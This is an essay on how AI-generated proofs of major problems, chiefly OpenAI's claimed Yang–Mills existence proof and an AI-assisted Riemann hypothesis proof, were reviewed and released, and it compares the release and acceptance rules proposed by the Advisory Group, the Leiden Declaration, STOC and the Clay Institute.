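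Releasing the papers also angered people. According to Aaronson, a group calling itself the Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI for the October release, saying "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done". He compared this to G. H. Hardy responding to the letters that Srinivasa Ramanujan, a self-taught mathematician, sent him from India by asking who had requested all those strange new identities. Aaronson also stressed that the association speaks only for its members, and he wants mathematicians to keep pressing AI companies to behave better.

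The association has a point about labour. The Mathathon letter argues more carefully that, after each announcement, mathematicians feel compelled to verify, explain and sometimes discredit the result, without pay or credit. That is a reason to release fewer papers at a time, with better explanations and citations. It doesn't justify announcing theorems while hiding the proofs, because mathematicians would then have the same questions and no way to answer them.

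### What OpenAI gave the physicists

OpenAI tried a different approach on 26 October, when its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced three discoveries, in mathematics, computer science and physics. It called the manuscripts "a form of raw research data" that experts would have to turn into understanding. For each discovery, the company had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds". DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) lists their duties as reading and verifying the proof, explaining it in a form people can follow, checking whether it credits earlier work, and deciding how to release the material.

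OpenAI immediately published the paper on the computer science result, a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis. The physicists chose to "hold off" and write up the work themselves.

Their result concerned Yang–Mills theory, which Chen-Ning Yang and Robert Mills introduced in 1954. As 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) explains, theories of this type describe electromagnetism and the two nuclear forces, which are all the fundamental forces except gravity. DoNews explains the idea with clocks. If everyone in the world puts their clocks forward an hour, nothing important changes, because Beijing is still an hour behind Japan. If each city sets its clock as it pleases, travellers need a table of the differences between neighbouring cities. In a Yang–Mills theory, the field that carries the force takes the place of this table, although it compares something more complicated than the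 time of day.

Physicists use approximations and simulations to calculate with these theories, and the answers agree very well with experiment. Mathematicians want to know whether the full theory, with no approximations, can be defined in a way that satisfies a precise set of axioms. A proof would show that the theory "exists", which is the first of the two parts of the Yang–Mills Millennium problem. The second part is to prove a mass gap, meaning that the lightest particle has a mass greater than zero. OpenAI did not claim to have proved this second part.

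The physicist who writes the blog 4 gravitons had not expected AI to take on this problem soon. It seemed hard partly for social reasons, because experts might disagree about which axioms and which kind of construction were good enough. That made it a poor candidate for a proof that only a few people could read.

OpenAI took its proof to David Gross of the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics in Santa Barbara. KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* introduced him as the chair of a collaboration to interpret the result. Gross shared a Nobel Prize for showing that in some Yang–Mills theories the force grows weaker at short distances. He recruited four others:

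- Arthur Jaffe, a leading figure in making such theories mathematically rigorous
- Michael Douglas, who had followed progress on the problem for twenty years
- Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov, both mathematically minded theorists

Five better-qualified readers would be hard to find. But the blogger at 4 gravitons thought OpenAI had gone to Gross to win the approval of someone many physicists regard as a pillar of the field.

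### Thirty days of withholding

The committee said in its first statement that it had a responsibility to check an important claim carefully before distributing it. By the next morning, the Advisory Group had asked for the proof to be published. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on the social network Mathstodon, the group expressed great respect for the five physicists but argued that understanding should develop in the open, "with everyone given the same access". It added that OpenAI had said it was waiting for the Lean proof, and that since the company now described that proof as complete, there was "no scientific reason" to wait any longer. Numerama's *« Aucune raison scientifique de retarder » la preuve* (2026) reported that only the five physicists had been able to read the proof.

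The two sides were closer than this suggests. Jaffe, who could now read the claimed solution, had written the Clay Institute's official description of the Yang–Mills problem with Edward Witten, a member of the Advisory Group, which was asking for the solution's release.

In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) gave a progress update in a second statement on 3 November. They were concentrating on the Lean proof for pure Yang–Mills theory, which contains the force field but no matter such as quarks. They wanted to confirm that the proof's definitions and theorem matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and that the proof agreed with the written version. They hoped to release the Lean proof the following week and promised a full day's notice of any release so that people outside the committee could prepare.

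Two days later, Numerama's *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (2026) described the committee as under pressure from mathematicians. The Lean proof would come soon, but another 1,147 pages would come later.

The committee kept to its timetable. Lausson (2026) reports in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* that the committee announced the release on Monday 9 November and that the proof appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub the next day, with a part still missing. Outsiders had waited 15 days for the Lean proof.

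In their fourth statement, on 25 November, Douglas and colleagues released all their remaining material from OpenAI exactly as they had received it. They marked each item as unassessed and listed the problems they knew about. They still believed in checking work before release, but had concluded that the group applying a release policy should not also set it. They wanted physicists to discuss the matter openly, preferably through a professional society, and promised that until then they would not delay any release.

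### The theorem that was too weak

By then the committee had finished checking OpenAI's first submission and had found two faults in it.

One problem was in the formal theorem that OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim, which the committee said was initially "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory in question was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them.

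A simpler example shows how a theorem can be too weak even though the construction behind it is sound. Suppose someone wants to prove that the exponential function exists, and offers this theorem: "There is a function that equals its own rate of change everywhere." The theorem is true and Lean would accept a proof of it, but it doesn't show that the exponential function exists, because the function that is 0 everywhere also equals its own rate of change. Adding the condition that the function equals 1 at 0 rules out the zero function but not the exponential function. If the author constructed the exponential function in the original proof, the construction needs no repair, but somebody still has to prove that it meets the extra condition.

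Many quantum field theories satisfy the usual axioms, including some in which particles pass through each other without any effect, so a theorem showing only that some such theory exists would not be about Yang–Mills. The committee's statement doesn't describe the stronger tests, but Jaffe and Witten's description of the Millennium problem suggests what one could involve. They ask that the theory behave at short distances as physicists' calculations predict, with the force growing weaker as in the work that won Gross his prize, which would rule out a theory without forces.

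This is the same kind of fault as the mistranslations in the Millennium collection, and finding it required people who knew what physicists mean by Yang–Mills theory.

The other fault was that OpenAI's submission did not properly credit the earlier work its construction relies on. Confidential review had not prevented the same fault in May, when the unit distance proof came out with praise from early readers but without credit for very similar ideas. The difference may be that the Yang–Mills committee had made fair attribution part of its job. People who are asked only whether a proof is right may not look for missing citations.

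### What the review achieved

OpenAI's theorem did not establish the existence of Yang–Mills theory. If OpenAI had posted everything on 26 October with a note that Lean had accepted the proof, many readers would have believed that Lean had confirmed the theory's existence. The five physicists prevented that misunderstanding, and when the Lean proof came out, people who could not have judged the definitions themselves had an expert opinion of them.

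Gross and colleagues compare their delay to the few days that the main online archive of physics papers holds a submission while its moderators examine it. They argue that their own questions are harder than the moderators' and need more time. They had neither expected nor asked for OpenAI's proof, so they also wanted a policy that they could apply to anyone. This defence is reasonable, because the committee's five members had received more than a thousand pages from a company and were risking their own reputations if they put the material online before reading it.

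It is a weaker defence of the arrangement, because the committee showed that an expert check was valuable but not that it had to come before release. The same five people could have found the same two faults after the evidence was public. Delay helps only if it prevents a false impression from spreading, and OpenAI had already spread any such impression by announcing the result while the committee held back the evidence.

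The announcement's most ambitious claim shows the harm in withholding material. OpenAI had described part of the work as an existence proof for "a unified completion of the Standard Model", the theory that covers all known particles and three of the four fundamental forces. On the day the committee released the rest of the material, theHigherGeometer quoted a critic who had looked through it and called this description "simply fraudulent". The construction is based on SU(5), a symmetry that would merge the three forces into one. Since the forces look separate in experiments, a realistic theory needs something to break the symmetry. According to the critic, the construction has no way to do this and also lacks the Higgs field, which gives many of the particles in the Standard Model their mass.

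"Fraudulent" implies an intention to deceive, which a missing Higgs field doesn't prove. But if the critic is right about the contents, OpenAI misdescribed its own theorem, and specialists could have pointed this out within a day or two of seeing it. Instead, for a month, nobody outside the committee could test the claim.

### What exclusive access cost everyone else

OpenAI acknowledged the basic problem in its October post. Choosing the first shepherds, it wrote, "creates asymmetry of information". Other AI-written proofs from the same weeks suggest how much outsiders could have done with the files:

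| Result | What the public had on the day of the announcement | What outsiders had done about two days later |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential time hypothesis, 26 October | OpenAI's paper and Lean proof | Calculated the input size at which the algorithm starts to help, and posted two simpler proofs |
| Riemann hypothesis, 20 November | Alpöge's Lean files | Run the proof through several independent checkers and confirmed that it proved the right statement |
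| Yang–Mills existence, 26 October | OpenAI's description | Asked for the files |

The comparison is a little unfair to the committee. The exponential time hypothesis is easy to state, and Mathlib already contained a vetted statement of the Riemann hypothesis. The definitions for Yang–Mills were much more open to dispute, so outsiders would also have needed longer. But having many readers helps most when a theorem's definitions are open to dispute.

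Ethan Sussman and Levent Alpöge, who were among those without access, had been using AI on the same problem, the existence of Yang–Mills theory, and had posted their unfinished work online. In OpenAI's rough timeline, its result came before their posting, according to 4 gravitons. Sussman and Alpöge could not read OpenAI's work or check whether it came first, though OpenAI could read theirs.

The mathematicians whose earlier ideas OpenAI's proof used without credit also lost out, because they couldn't see the proof. They were probably the people most likely to notice the omission. The committee noticed it for them, but might not have. With the May proof and the August packing paper, mathematicians recognized what was missing by reading the published text.

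Exclusive access can also create a conflict of interest for the readers. The five physicists meant to write up the result, which would have given them a long head start on explaining and extending it. They also offered to assess other people's work on four-dimensional Yang–Mills theory and received several submissions. A rival researcher might hesitate to send an unfinished proof to people who had OpenAI's proof and were writing about it. There is no sign that any of the five misused what they knew. Journals have rules for such conflicts, but this committee had to draw up its own as it went along.

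The history of Yang–Mills theory is an argument for publishing imperfect work. The 1954 theory had a serious flaw, because it predicted a charged particle with no mass, which does not exist in nature. According to DoNews, Yang recalled in 2019 that he and Mills hesitated for a long time but published it, partly because it was so beautiful. Wolfgang Pauli had reached similar results earlier, but he could not solve the problem of the massless particle and chose not to publish. Other physicists were later able to find ways around the flaw because Yang and Mills had published the theory.

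If OpenAI had published the formal theorem and its definitions on 26 October and left the rest with the committee for a fixed time, the committee and the Advisory Group could both have had most of what they wanted. Anyone who understood quantum field theory and Lean could then have started looking for the weakness that evening.

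## The release and acceptance rules now proposed

The Yang–Mills committee had to devise its release policy while already holding OpenAI's files. By then other groups had proposed general rules. Some cover what a developer should publish with a result, and others set the conditions under which a conference, journal or prize committee should accept it.

### What the Advisory Group asks of developers

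The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence published its recommendations on 29 September 2026, eight days after OpenAI announced more than 100 solved problems without releasing the proofs. The group first asks AI companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other researchers can't use. The other recommendations are for companies that continue such testing anyway. The group says "a clear plurality" of survey respondents supported the recommendations, which could mean fewer than half.

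What a company should do depends on whether anyone understands the proof. If a mathematician fully understands it and takes responsibility for it, that person should post the paper, submit it to a journal and give talks about it, as is customary.

Two mathematicians had already worked much like this in July, though with models that anyone can use. Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026), in *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, present five new results about Banach spaces. One shows that every infinite-dimensional complex Banach space contains infinitely many vectors of length 1 that are all at least 1 + ε apart, for some fixed ε above zero, even after you multiply any of them by a complex number of absolute value 1. AI models produced the arguments. The mathematicians then checked and edited them, fixed minor mistakes and took responsibility for the text. They also posted the original AI output so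 readers can see what they changed.

If nobody understands the proof, the Advisory Group asks the company for much more:

- It should search the literature for related ideas and cite the papers that introduced them, even if the model found the ideas independently.
- A model should rewrite the proof as a conventional paper, with a friendly introduction and precise statements.
- Each result should come with the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost.
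- As far as possible, the company should formalize the proof and include a challenge file for Comparator, which contains the theorem with the proof left blank. If that would take too long, it should state how much Lean has checked. For example, a Lean proof might assume a well-known theorem that nobody has formalized yet.
- The company should explain how it came to try the model on that problem. If it releases many results at once, it should also report how it chose the problems and how many of similar difficulty the model failed to solve.
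- The papers should go into a scholarly repository that no AI company controls, with a permanent identifier for each paper and a record of every change.
- The company should pay for the work of understanding the result, but existing nonprofit institutions should decide who gets the money.

This division leaves a gap, because the requests about prompts, costs and failures apply only to proofs that nobody understands. A company whose model solved ten problems out of 1,000 could have its own mathematicians study the ten proofs until they understood them, then publish ten ordinary papers without mentioning the 990 failures. Mathematicians don't normally report their failures either, but the company would be using the successes to sell its model.

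### How much of this OpenAI did

OpenAI's next release came a week later, on 6 October, and its announcement said that OpenAI had drawn on the group's advice. The table compares the requests with that announcement and with the count by Leech and colleagues.

| The group's request | OpenAI's release of 6 October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on internal models | OpenAI declined, and called such testing important |
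| Name the model | "An internal frontier model" |
| Prompts and summarized reasoning for each result | Both, for ten of the 372 problems |
| Time and cost | An average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, but no price |
| Formal proofs where possible | Complete Lean proofs for 42% of results, with more promised |
| Number of failures | A total of about 4,000 problems attempted |
| Good citations and readable papers | A promise to improve them in future releases |
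| A repository outside the company's control | OpenAI's own page on GitHub, while it looked for alternatives |
| Money for human understanding | A promise to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

Some of the shortfall is excusable, because nobody could search the literature properly for 372 problems in a week. The group had also asked companies to release results "as soon as possible", which leaves less time to find citations. The missing prompts are harder to excuse, because OpenAI's staff only had to copy them from their own records.

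The choice of repository matters if a paper turns out to be wrong. GitHub keeps a history of changes, but a page's owner can rewrite that history or delete the page. An outside archive would stop a company from quietly removing an embarrassing paper. OpenAI did not say in its announcement who will choose the workshops that receive funding. If OpenAI chooses them, it will be directing how mathematicians come to understand its results, which the group specifically wanted to avoid.

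### Whether companies should stop testing open problems

The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) rejected the whole release the next day. It called the publication of more than 700 files at once "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. It also accused OpenAI of ignoring the Advisory Group's central request to stop testing.

OpenAI did ignore that request, but AHM exaggerates how central it was to the recommendations, most of which are about how to release results. OpenAI already had more than 100 results when the group made the request, and keeping them secret would also have gone against the group's advice.

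The best argument for stopping is that a company with a secret model and a large computing budget can suddenly take over a problem that other people have worked on for years, and those people can't use the same model to compete. OpenAI replies that it needs to evaluate its internal models on mathematics to build better tools for scientists. That is a good reason to test the models, but not every test has to use an open problem.

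The second round of First Proof is one alternative. The organisers gave four AI systems ten problems whose solutions mathematicians had found but not published, and experts refereed the answers. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, reports that at least one system passed on seven of the ten, for tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. The organisers then released the logs, costs and referee reports, according to Acuaviva and Acuaviva. This shows that releasing complete records is practical, at least for a set of ten problems.

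Such tests take a lot of experts' time, though, and solving ten small problems doesn't show that a model can solve a famous one. Stopping work on open problems would also delay theorems that other researchers could use. The case for a complete stop is therefore weaker than the case for better warning and disclosure.

### The Leiden Declaration

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) came out in June, before the disputed releases. A working group convened by Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology wrote it over eight months, after a conference in Leiden with about 60 participants. It contains 23 recommendations for mathematicians, their organizations and policymakers. Tao notes that the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it.

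Under the declaration, authors should disclose any AI models, proof assistants and other mathematical software they used. Only humans can be authors, and they alone are responsible for the correctness of the argument and the citations. If they can't trace where an idea came from, they should say so in the paper. Professional organizations should insist on peer-reviewed publication, which press releases and blog posts can support but not replace. They might also require a human description of the central argument.

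The disclosure rule applies whether or not anybody understands the proof, so it would close part of the gap in the Advisory Group's scheme. But the declaration has no rule about failed attempts and no deadline for releasing a proof. It also acknowledges that mathematicians have no recognized role in companies' decisions, and asks only that collaborations between mathematicians and companies meet the standards expected of colleagues.

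In the blog post *The Leiden Declaration*, profbachman admires much of the declaration but argues that its recommendations protect the culture of mathematics more than its values. This is a good objection to the rule on peer review, because if the value at stake is certainty, Lean can provide more of it than referees can, as it did for the Riemann hypothesis. The objection is much weaker against the rules on disclosure and citation, which help readers with questions that cannot be settled by checking a proof.

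Peter Woit proposed a stricter disclosure rule in *A Modest Proposal* (2026), the day after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement. Anyone who uses AI agents to find a proof would have to explain in detail how they did it, as experimental scientists describe their equipment. A commenter named Andrew objected that a computer-checked proof is already more reproducible than most mathematics, and that nobody asks mathematicians to make their inspiration repeatable. Woit answered that he wanted mathematicians to understand what these tools do, not to repeat every result. Andrew is right that confirming the theorem doesn't require this explanation, but other researchers could use it to improve their own methods.

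### Authors who have to explain their work

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has gone beyond recommendations and adopted new policies. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI lets people solve important open problems without understanding them, and that such authors probably couldn't answer basic questions after a talk.

For the 2027 conference, every author must be human, and nobody may be an author on more than five papers. Authors must post the paper publicly and disclose any substantial use of AI. They must also submit a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one of them explains on camera the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the hardest steps. They may use AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk.

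STOC's *Author Video Instructions* give the rule some force, because the organisers treat a paper without a video as withdrawn and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. But nobody has to watch the videos. If each of the 1,665 papers on STOC's public list has a 25-minute video, watching them all once would take almost 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the committee's 99 members. That is manageable, though reviewers also have to read the papers.

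The limit of five papers didn't keep submissions down. The two previous conferences had about 800 each, and the organisers had expected between 1,200 and 1,600 this time, or perhaps many more without new rules. A recorded talk is also an imperfect test, because an author could learn a script that AI wrote. Live questions would be harder to prepare for. The organisers call all these rules experiments, and they won't announce decisions on the papers until 1 February 2027.

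Tao suggests a similar test for mathematics in general. Authors should publish a result only if they can convincingly show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it, with correct mathematics and proper credit. He adds that mathematicians should regard a proof as unfinished until somebody can explain it properly, and that a successful formal check doesn't change this. He wrote this in August 2026, three months before Alpöge posted 17 million lines of Lean that no human could explain.

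### The Clay Institute's prize rules

The Millennium Prizes, worth $1 million each, have the strictest conditions. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), which contains the rules its directors approved in 2018, requires a solution to appear first in a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute. The solution must then survive rigorous examination for at least two years and achieve "general acceptance in the global mathematics community". After that, the institute may appoint a committee of at least three people, including two experts in the field, to examine it.

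To judge acceptance, the institute can consider articles and books about the solution, conferences that discuss it and awards it has won. The institute has sole discretion at almost every stage. It doesn't have to explain its decisions, and its deliberations normally stay secret for 50 years, so outsiders can't check how it applied the rules.

The two-year wait for the Riemann hypothesis hasn't started, because Alpöge's Lean files and four-page note have not appeared in a refereed publication. If a journal published a full proof in June 2028, the earliest date for a prize would normally be June 2030. The wait could be shorter, because the institute can relax its conditions on the publication if experts advise that a published solution is likely to be correct. The only Millennium Prize awarded so far took longer. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003,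 and the institute announced the prize in 2010.

On 4 December 2026 the Clay Mathematics Institute published *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), a statement about Alpöge's proof. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that formal verification alone isn't enough for the prize and that mathematicians must also understand the proof. The 2018 rules don't mention understanding, but the institute has the sole right to interpret them. Its interpretation is sensible, because mathematicians can hardly examine a proof for two years if they can't follow it.

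The institute has been similarly cautious about Navier–Stokes. In September, it called the problem apparently settled but added that it would evaluate the solution and assign credit under its usual rules. On 23 November, the institute still listed both Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis as "active", according to MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*.

Assigning credit could be the harder part. The institute pays special attention to whether a solution depends crucially on insights that someone else published earlier, and it can recommend including that person in the award. This could help Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, who published the basic approach. If the institute can't settle who deserves credit, it may award no prize.

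### Is a proof that nobody understands accepted mathematics?

Tao and the Clay Institute both require human understanding, but they don't dispute that Lean can show a theorem to be true. The disagreement is about whether a theorem whose verified proof nobody understands should count as accepted mathematics or only as a fact that people may use.

People can use such a fact without knowing anything about how its proof works. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld proved that, if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate by less than √x × ln x / (8π) for every x from 2,657 up. When x is a trillion, the estimate could be off by about 1.1 million in a count of 37.6 billion primes. Until November, anyone who relied on this bound had to add "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". Alpöge's proof lets them drop that condition.

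People who think verification should be enough can also cite the precedent of the theorem about colouring Pythagorean triples, which mathematicians accept although nobody will ever read its proof. Human understanding is fallible too, as Kempe's mistaken proof of the four colour theorem shows.

The Pythagorean precedent is less helpful than it looks, because Heule, Kullmann and Marek would pass Tao's test, while nobody could yet give an expert talk about the Riemann proof. They couldn't talk an audience through every case, but they could explain how their method works and why it settles the question. An expert talk requires only the structure of the argument and its main ideas, which is much less than the complete survey Tymoczko wanted.

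Tao's main argument for requiring understanding is that mathematicians want more from a proof than a solved problem. Solving a hard problem used to bring other benefits, such as new techniques, trained students and better textbooks, so mathematicians could treat the number of solved problems as a rough measure of progress. AI can now produce the solution without these benefits. Tao describes several stages after verification, in which somebody explains the proof clearly, other mathematicians absorb it into their work, and it finally reaches the textbooks in its best form.

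This is a strong reason to value explanation, but it doesn't make an unexplained theorem doubtful. A related argument, that people need to understand a proof to catch mistakes in what it claims, is weaker still. The Yang–Mills committee found OpenAI's theorem too weak by understanding its statement, not every step of its proof. Mathematicians already understand the two-line statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

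Tao's rule could also do harm if authors applied it to any kind of release. If Alpöge had waited until he could give an expert talk, nobody outside Anthropic could have checked the proof, and the people most likely to explain it wouldn't have had it. The Advisory Group's approach is better here because the group wants companies to release the result promptly and then pay for the work of understanding it. The two rules are compatible if "publish" means acceptance by a journal.

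Understanding is also hard to define for a very large proof. The classification of finite simple groups is spread over hundreds of papers by about a hundred authors, and few people, if any, have known all of it. Mathematicians accept it partly because different experts can explain different parts. A fair condition for accepting an AI proof would therefore let many people share the work of understanding it.

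Recording the two verdicts separately is more useful. MathWorld does this in a table that lists the Riemann hypothesis as "active" according to the Clay Institute but "solved" as mathematics. Other researchers can then use the theorem immediately, while prizes and journal publication remain as rewards for explaining it. Those rewards matter because explaining somebody else's proof is slow and usually earns less credit than proving something new. The mathematicians in Harvard CMSA's report want universities to change this by recognizing more kinds of scholarly work and publishing more exposition.

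### Which rules bind anyone

| | Advisory Group | Leiden Declaration | Clay Institute | STOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What authors or companies must release | Paper, prompts, reasoning summary, time, cost and failures, with a formal proof where possible | Paper, with the tools disclosed and a formal proof where feasible | Paper with a complete solution | Complete paper and AI disclosure, plus a private video |
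| When | As soon as possible | No deadline | At least two years before a prize | By the conference deadlines |
| Where | Repository that no AI company controls | Peer-reviewed journal, book or proceedings | Refereed publication of worldwide repute | Public preprint server and the conference's list |
| Who must understand the proof | Nobody at first, but people should later | Its authors must take responsibility for it | Mathematicians generally | At least one author |
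| Who pays for checking and explaining | The company pays for explaining | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| What happens to those who don't comply | Nothing | Nothing, unless a journal or society adopts the rules | No prize | Withdrawal or rejection |

Only the rules in the last two columns are binding, and only on people who want the prize or a place at the conference. Those people include most academic computer scientists, whose careers depend partly on publishing at conferences such as STOC. An AI company that can announce a theorem on its own website may not be among them. The prize is also a weak incentive for such a company, since it is a small fraction of what the computing behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof would have cost a customer.

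The Advisory Group and the Leiden Declaration therefore depend on goodwill. When the Yang–Mills committee held back OpenAI's proof, the Advisory Group could only ask for it. A commenter on Woit's post thought mathematicians had no leverage, because even a complete academic boycott would hardly affect the companies' income.

Companies want experts to confirm and praise their results, which gives mathematicians leverage. AHM's call to stop working with OpenAI is an attempt to use it. But errors and missing credits would take longer to find if the best-qualified mathematicians refused to examine the company's proofs, and other researchers might rely on those proofs in the meantime.
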